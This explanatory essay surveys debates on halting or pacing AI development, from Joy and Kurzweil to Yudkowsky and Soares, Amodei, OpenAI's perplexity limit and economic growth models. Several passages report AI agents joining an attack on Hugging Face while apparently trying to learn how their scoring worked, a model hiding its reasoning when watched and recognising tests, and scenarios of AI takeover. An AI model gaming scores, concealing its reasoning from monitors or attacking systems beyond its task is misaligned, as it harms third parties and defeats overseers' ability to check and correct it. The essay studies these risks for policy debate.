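Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. Until then he had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil convinced him they might be only decades away. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines out of individual molecules) could make humans an endangered species.

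Joy's argument starts from self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot, an engineered microbe or a molecular machine might copy itself, so the harm from a single accident or attack could keep growing on its own. Joy also contrasted these technologies with nuclear weapons, which have stayed in the hands of governments because they need rare materials and large facilities. He expected the new technologies to need neither, so knowledge alone would let a small group do enormous harm.

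Joy also looked for a defence and found none he trusted. Some nanotechnologists had suggested releasing defensive machines to act as an immune system for the living world. He replied that a shield strong enough to work would itself be dangerous, and might attack living things as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that if people could neither contain the technologies nor shield themselves, the only realistic course was "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. He proposed inspections and an oath for scientists, modelled on the one doctors take.

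Joy also described a slower danger. He quoted a long passage by Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who had killed three people with home-made bombs and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski argued that even if people never handed power to machines and machines never seized it, people could come to depend on them so heavily that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. Joy loathed Kaczynski but thought his reasoning needed an answer. A shield would be useless against this loss of power because there would be no attack.

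### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil accepted most of the dangers but rejected the remedy. In *The Singularity Is Near* he asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments are cancelled because somebody might misuse the same methods. He thought that only a totalitarian government could enforce so broad a ban, and that even then the least responsible people would continue the work in secret, while responsible scientists would lose the tools they needed to build defences.

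He did support what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up a few specific things within a field and pursuing the rest. His example was a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. A safer machine would need instructions from a central source, which the operators could switch off. As evidence that defences can keep up, he pointed to computer viruses, which replicate themselves but have done far less damage than computer networks have done good.

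Narrow relinquishment works best where people can separate the dangerous part of a field from the useful part. That is hard with general AI, because a model that can search for a new drug can often also search for flaws in a bank's software. Kurzweil also conceded that no purely technical strategy would contain a superhuman AI, because a greater intelligence would find a way around the precautions of a lesser one. He relied instead on the hope that the machines would grow out of human society and absorb its values, so his case for narrow relinquishment is weakest for AI, the technology that matters most here.

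If knowledge alone is enough to build something terrible, as Joy argued, inspectors would have to watch everybody, and relinquishment looks hopeless. The legal scholar John McGinnis similarly argued in 2010 that a ban on advanced AI would fail because the research is easy to hide and has many ordinary uses. So far, though, companies have needed enormous data centres to train the most capable models, which makes AI more like the atomic bomb than Joy expected. Later advocates of refusal have therefore had a more practical proposal.

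### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 in order to build a superintelligence, and then gradually became convinced that the first one would probably kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, set out the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines can become far better than humans at predicting and steering the world, and companies are trying to build such machines.
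2. Developers grow these systems by training, and can neither choose nor read off what a system will pursue.
3. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks gives it aims, but these will be only loosely related to the ones its developers wanted.
4. Almost any such aims would be better served by a world without free human beings, who use up resources and might build a rival machine.
5. A superintelligence that wanted people out of the way would succeed.
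6. Developers would have no second attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone will die. Because this conclusion is limited to such methods, they are not rejecting superintelligence forever. They want an international agreement under which every country stops, because they argue that it makes no difference who builds one first.

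Researchers largely agree on the first two premises, apart from those who doubt that superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares support the third with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection in effect trained people to seek energy-rich food, but people then invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Critics reply that developers have much finer control than natural selection had, because they can choose the training material, inspect the results and try again.

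An incident in July 2026 gives the third premise some support. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Nobody had given them that aim, but training for high scores could plausibly have produced it. OpenAI contained the agents afterwards, so the incident is poor evidence for the fifth and sixth premises.

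The philosopher William MacAskill, in a review of the book, objected that an AI's values could be flawed without being catastrophic, and that the book's argument depends on a sudden leap in ability. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those lessons may not apply to a system capable of defeating people, because a weak system has reason to behave well whatever its goals, and it loses that reason once it is strong enough.

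People can support a halt without being as certain as the title sounds. Someone who gave premises 3 to 6 an 80% chance each, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four hold at about 41% (0.8⁴). No regulator would license a drug or a reactor with a risk close to that. This calculation can mislead, because the premises are not independent and the percentages are guesses, but it shows why the dispute over a ban is partly about how much risk is acceptable.

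### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The first proposal for a halt that attracted worldwide attention was much milder. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments force the laboratories to stop if they would not do so themselves. More than 30,000 people signed it.

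No leading laboratory paused. Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, announced his own AI company that July. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought the pause it proposed was too little, and wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down the whole effort. The letter still helped make the subject respectable. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in November governments held the first international summit on AI safety.

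In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence. The ban would end only once there was a wide consensus among scientists that developers could go ahead safely and keep control, and once the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. People with so little else in common could agree partly because the Statement is very short and doesn't say who would enforce the ban.

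The condition about consensus could be called circular, since researchers may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without having one to study. But engineers have to use theory and smaller experiments to justify a new type of reactor before they switch it on, so asking for evidence in advance is not absurd. A more serious worry is that nobody has defined either condition, so a few stubborn scientists could keep the ban in place for ever, or a government could declare that its public had agreed. Still, the condition about public consent adds a reason for refusal that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not supply, because a person who thought superintelligence perfectly safe could refuse it if most people did not want it.

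Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks it is too late for conditions and studies. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Miotti urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot", an incident that frightens people without destroying them. *A Narrow Path* (2024), an earlier plan by Miotti and three co-writers, proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years and forbidding the use of AI to improve AI at machine speed. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that people could still use today's chatbots under such a halt.

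### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the 2023 letter came too early to be useful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely deceive people or act on their own, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

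Two developments changed his mind about speed. First, he believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because it now helps build its successors, and he fears that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

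Amodei therefore wants to limit how fast AI becomes more capable, without stopping training. He hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use that time, including for alignment, more testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). In September he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

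In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for a law covering only companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains each of them:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
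- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have access much like an employee's, on the model of supervisors who work inside banks.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
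- **Pacing.** Regulators would block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but suggests no figures for the levels.

He rejects anything stronger, writing that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

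The point about authoritarian states is a reason for one country not to stop alone, but it is much weaker if everybody stops. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would favour a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Only the benefits and the belief in safety are reasons against a pause that everyone joins, and a pause would delay the benefits without necessarily losing them. Much therefore depends on whether people can build superintelligence safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that they can but never explains why he believes it.

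### How the speed limit would work

The speed limit is the most specific of the five principles. A company that finished a model much more capable than its earlier ones would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. The delay would give human researchers time to study the new model first.

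A fixed wait before each new model can work on its successor would rule out Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each round of design takes half as long as the last. If the wait is w days, n generations take at least n × w days, however fast the design work becomes. A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait allows about six.

Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make the next generation more capable. By the same arithmetic, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, so it would do little to limit the pace if design work became very fast. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that the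 company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once.

Even a 90-day wait would leave gaps. The rule limits the number of steps in a year but not their size, and one large step might be enough to lose control. A company could also keep using the previous model to help design the next one during the wait. And someone has to decide which models count as "much more capable", since a company that improved its models in small increments might otherwise never have to wait.

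Some people think the rule would restrict too much. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a writer who works at OpenAI, speaking in a personal capacity, accepts that laws should stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without real human oversight. But engineers have long used AI to improve AI, much as people use iron tools to make more iron. The writer fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead governments to restrict this too, and that this would do great harm to medicine, growth and national security. The complaint applies to the waiting period because it would keep a new model even from engineers who were fully in charge of it.

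The same essay quotes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Sceptics noted that the company had removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on compute had grown even faster. If compute explains most of the gain, limiting AI's role in the research would slow progress less than Amodei hopes.

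### OpenAI's limit relative to people

OpenAI published a rival proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, within hours of Amodei's second essay. Its co-authors are Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They propose limiting how intelligent AI may become compared with people, and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

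Altman and Brockman's limit on AI capability relative to people is stricter than Amodei's position in one respect. Amodei would let capability rise as long as safety keeps up, whereas Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They would raise the limit as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow", which would allow for the merger that Altman has favoured. They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

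Any such limit needs a yardstick, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its log-perplexity is

−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

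Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports how the company's models scored on its private code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what he calls transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve problems that had been open for years. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving those problems.

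Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading, and recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

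Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in the measure:

- Laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- A score does not correspond to any particular task, so nobody can tell from it what a model will be able to do.
- Perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity.
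- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is truly unpredictable. Near that floor, a small improvement in perplexity could mean a large gain in intelligence.

The most damaging problem may be that perplexity leaves out later training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training, and a limit on perplexity alone would not have stopped it. OpenAI does propose to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, but the limit would then depend heavily on those evaluations.

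Perplexity is also an odd measure for a limit "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at guessing the next token than even quite small language models. By this measure, AI passed humans years ago, when it could hardly write a coherent essay, so perplexity doesn't show how far ahead of people a model is in the ways that affect control.

Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the November proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open, and that outsiders cannot check the published scores. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said its details will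 matter a lot.

### Building the brakes first

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that people who disagree about whether to stop AI development should still want the ability to stop it. Safety research takes time, he argues, and at some stage there may not be enough time to make the next generation of AI safe. Anyone who thinks this is a realistic possibility but still rules out restraint has, in effect, no plan for surviving it. Using AI to do the safety research would help, but those systems would also need time.

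Carlsmith particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", or creating the ability to restrain AI before there is proof that it will be needed. Laws, inspectors and agreements take years to set up, while evidence of danger might come only months before a disaster. The ability to stop would also be useful to someone who doubts the danger, provided that it is cheap to build. Fist and Khan take much the same view in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They recommend preparations that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

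Carlsmith is less sure that restraint would work in practice. The chips behind frontier AI come from a narrow supply chain, which gives governments something to control. Progress in algorithms is much harder to detect or prevent, and it lets developers do more with whatever chips governments fail to control. A halt might therefore become less stable the longer it lasted.

He also separates "red-lighting", which stops progress, from "green-lighting", in which a body examines a new system and approves the next step. An international body could hardly approve a system without learning a lot about how it works, so rival countries might have to share their best algorithms. Stopping is simpler to arrange, but if a stop cannot hold for long, someone will soon have to decide what may go ahead.

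Slowing down could also do harm. Carlsmith's main concerns are that international control could concentrate power in a few hands, and that democracies could unwisely give up their lead to authoritarian states. He also mentions an overhang, in which the means of progress pile up during a slowdown and then reach an unprepared society all at once. He still concludes that people should try hard to make restraint possible.

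### What the two camps say against each other

The main objection to pacing is that it still ends in superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a slower approach only postpones the deaths they predict. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, also objects on grounds of control. Every plan the blogger knows of for living with superintelligence amounts to handing over control, collapses, or is worse, and the only exception is not to build it.

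The strength of the case for pacing depends on how long alignment will take. If another year or two of research would be enough, pacing could make the difference between failure and success. If the problem needs thirty years, a delay of a year or two would gain almost nothing, and pacing would help much only if the rules held companies back for as long as the research took. Amodei's fifth principle would in theory do that, since regulators would block any model whose safety had not kept up. Such a law could become a halt with no fixed end. It would then differ from the 2025 Statement only in who decides when to continue, because Amodei leaves the decision to an expert agency, while the Statement calls for broad scientific agreement and the public's consent.

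Some people already hold views between those of the camps. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The usual objection to a ban is that nobody could enforce it and that whoever broke it would gain. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that Chinese companies are already close to the frontier. If the United States paused and China did not, Chinese models would catch up with the American ones and then pass them, and the danger would come from Chinese models instead. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but Yudkowsky and Soares ask for every country to stop. Pacing has the same problem in a milder form, since a company that waits 90 days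 lets any rival that doesn't wait gain 90 days on it. Cheating on a ban would bring a larger gain, because everyone who complied would make no progress for as long as the ban lasted.

Pachocki has a different reason to keep going. Willison (2026) quotes a September essay in which Pachocki argues that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents, though he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument is strong if attackers will keep getting better AI. An effective halt would prevent that, and defenders could still use existing models, so the argument assumes that attackers would get better AI despite a halt.

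### The proposers' interest

The companies that propose limits also sell the product. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* had already noted the tension between calling for restraint and raising money to grow. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's June call for a coordinated slowdown was genuine. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), safety experts argue that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Greg Casar, a member of Congress with a bill to outlaw superintelligence, calls for a ban instead.

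A company could gain from rules that slow its rivals, or from seeming responsible enough to be left alone. It could also have an honest reason to want such rules. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors when it paused some of its work in September, and a company in that position would prefer everyone to follow the same rules. Amodei himself says that self-regulation is not enough. He recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, but Anthropic is trying 14, which suggests that competition limits what a company will do on its own.

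This is a reason not to rely on the companies' word for facts that only they can see, though it doesn't show that the arguments for pacing are wrong. OpenAI's perplexity scores come from its private code, and the public version of METR's report on Anthropic has parts missing. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but thezvi writes that the laboratories have so far let them in without giving them an employee's full access, because the laboratories have trade secrets to protect.

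## The view that no such point is coming

People who doubt the singularity can still accept that AI will keep improving, and even that AI systems will help build better ones. They argue that such a feedback loop can exist and still be too weak to cause runaway improvement. How strong it would have to be is partly a mathematical question.

### How growth can reach infinity

Let Y be the thing that grows, such as population, economic output or the capability of AI systems, and suppose that it follows the equation

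dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is always a, and growth is only exponential. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as Y rises, and Y becomes infinite at the time

t* = 1/(a × b × Y₀^b)

where Y₀ is the starting value.

If a = 0.02, b = 1 and Y₀ = 1, Y starts by growing at 2% a year and doubles by year 25. It is then growing at 4%, so the next doubling takes half as long and ends at year 37.5. The third ends at year 43.75, and Y reaches infinity at year 50. Chalmers's speed explosion follows the same pattern.

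Small changes in b greatly change the outcome. With b = 0, Y reaches only about 2.7 by year 50. With b = −1, growth slows as Y rises, and Y reaches only 2 by then. With b = 0.1, Y goes to infinity, but only after 500 years. Growth starts at 2% a year in all these cases, so someone watching the first few years could hardly tell them apart.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* uses this sensitivity to object to forecasts of an economic explosion. In these forecasts, AI replaces human labour completely, so output depends only on things investment can multiply, such as machines and software. If the returns to adding more of them diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, but if the returns increase slightly, output accelerates towards infinity. The forecasts therefore depend on a number that nobody has measured in such an economy, and economists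 usually expect returns to diminish.

This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of infinity. It is a weaker reason to doubt the singularity in Ulam's sense, because human affairs could change beyond recognition long before anything became infinite. That would only require b to stay above zero for a few quick doublings.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this type appeared in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). It predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

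Biologists normally assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought that a species able to communicate might do the opposite. People can form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, which gives the equation above with b very close to 1. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

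N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. They gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and calculated that Napoleon, using the figures of his own day, could have found the date to within 30 years.

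The tone was partly joking. They wrote that technology had always kept up with the number of mouths to feed, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. But they also seriously wanted to persuade people to hold the population steady, which in 1960 would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

The formula predicted population well for several decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was ahead of the formula's prediction. After that, population growth diverged from the formula.

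| Start of year | Population by the 1960 formula | Actual population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

On 13 November 2026, the world's population was about 8.3 billion. The trend behind the forecast had begun to break within a decade of its publication. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. For most of history, better ways to grow wheat fed more people, who had more ideas. In the last century, parents in most of the world had fewer children as they became richer, so extra wealth no longer led to more people.

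In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) argues that this cut the loop between population and technology. He adds that AI might restore it, because a company that could pay for AI researchers would not have to wait for human ones to be born and grow up.

Smaller families were only the first limit the formula ran into. By late 2016 it implied that the population was growing by about 10% a year, well above the highest birth rates on record, so some limit missing from the equation was bound to take over before the date arrived. Sceptics can fairly say the same about any curve that rises to infinity, however well it fits the past. But the formula's feedback loop depended on childbirth, so its failure is weak evidence about a loop that depends on software.

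### What economists found in the long record

The economy might still have been accelerating after population growth slowed. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two kinds of curve to estimates of world output over two million years. A single curve of von Foerster's type went to infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. A series of exponential "modes", each with its own steady growth rate, missed by less than 2%, though it had more adjustable numbers. In the version Hanson preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years while they lived by farming. It would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over.

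In Hanson's history, growth never becomes infinite, but each new mode of growth was more than a hundred times faster than the last. If the next jump were of similar size, output would double about every two weeks. After a year, or 26 doublings, it would have grown by a factor of about 67 million, and it is hard to see how human affairs as we know them could survive even a few months of such growth. In the abstract of a later version, which gives a doubling time in days, Hanson writes that the data "weakly" suggest such a mode within a century. "Weakly" is right, because the estimate rests on two or three earlier jumps.

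The model has not predicted well so far. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier modes, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The model also predicted that the economy would speed up towards a 6.3-year doubling time. Hanson put the actual doubling time at roughly 15 years when he wrote, but by Roodman's figures the next doubling, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years.

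Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* contrasts Hanson's reading with the idea that growth has accelerated continuously. The difference affects how much warning people would have. Continuous acceleration would show up early as steadily rising growth rates, while a new mode could grow inside the old economy for years before it was large enough to affect the total.

Roodman tested continuous acceleration more carefully than anyone before him. His paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) adds random shocks to the equation at the start of this section, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole path, and fits it to world output since 10,000 BC. His estimate of b is 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last. Most of history falls close to the middle of the model's predicted range. In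 the model, starting from 2019, output goes to infinity in a median year of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make this explosion merely possible, but the chance of avoiding it came out at about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The acceleration in his model comes from ideas, which everyone can use at once. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If it doubles technology as well, output doubles again, to four. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so in the next round each input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36. Robert Solow, who built the most famous of the standard growth models, joked about models in which a quantity "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Standard models avoid this acceleration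 by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever people spend on it.

The model fits the last two centuries less well than the hundred centuries before them. It underestimates growth in the nineteenth century, and since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts. Its exponent implies that world output should double in about 13 years after 2019, which requires average growth of more than 5% a year. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year. Roodman does not expect output to become infinite either. New ideas take time to spread, and when he let economic activity use up natural resources in the model, it produced a boom followed by a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than textbook models suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

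The Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for a more specific cause in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*. He built a model in which computing can set off runaway growth, and found that whether it does depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If it replaces them easily, cheap computing can take over more and more of production, and growth accelerates. If production still needs people and materials in fairly fixed proportions, they limit growth. For example, if computers did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only ten times faster.

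Nordhaus then checked whether the economy showed the signs that such a process should produce, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. He concluded that the singularity was "not near". He published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so his data don't cover the effects of later AI systems. His method is still useful because it sets out what to measure.

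### AI as a normal technology

The most influential recent sceptics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue, without relying on long-run growth curves, that AI will transform society as electricity did, over decades and through many human decisions. By "normal" they mean that people should stop treating AI like a separate species, a habit they see in both hopeful and frightening visions of its future. They do not mean that AI is unimportant.

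They separate four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, a few people start using the products, and finally organisations adapt by changing how they work. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses the example of software, where the large language model is the invention and the AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to create simple apps, and adaptation might eventually bring extremely personalised software. A laboratory can release a better model within months, but adaptation depends on habits, training, law and the layout of workplaces.

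Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electric power. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and managers have good reason to wait.

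Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Passing a bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, most of which the exam doesn't test. In medicine, they cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis that missed about two thirds of cases when independent researchers studied it in a hospital. Since each stage has its own obstacles, they claim that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

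Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 business executives. About nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Obstacles outside the laboratories can also slow the work inside them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

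Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption answers Ulam better than it answers Vinge. Ways of living change when people adopt new things, so slow adoption means slow change. Vinge's claim was about superhuman minds, which might exist in a data centre before most firms had changed anything. Their separate reply to that claim is that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines can pass people, and they think what matters is power to change the world, which people also gain when they use AI as a tool. But slow adoption doesn't protect people from every kind of harm. A group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack didn't depend on anyone adopting them.

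Adoption can also be very quick in the AI industry, the one on which Good's argument depends. AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers with support from METR, have made the most careful attempt so far to measure that loop. They ask whether the acceleration of AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue even if a company's human staff and compute stopped growing. Self-sustaining acceleration isn't guaranteed even if AI systems do all the research, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. Good had thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

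In their simplest usable version, acceleration is self-sustaining if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same capability with less compute, divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the first number is about 1. For the third number, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and obtain about 6.5. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model scoring one point higher on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

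They test this by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

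The result could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A twofold gain, the upper end of what technical workers told METR in a separate survey, would give only about 4% a point. But the threshold is also uncertain. They list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. Using that in the formula instead of threefold growth lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. They also believe the gain per point has been rising, which an average over 16 points can hide. They conclude that the loop does not yet appear strong enough to sustain itself but may become so in the near future.

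Most of the measurements come from the companies or from people judging their own work.

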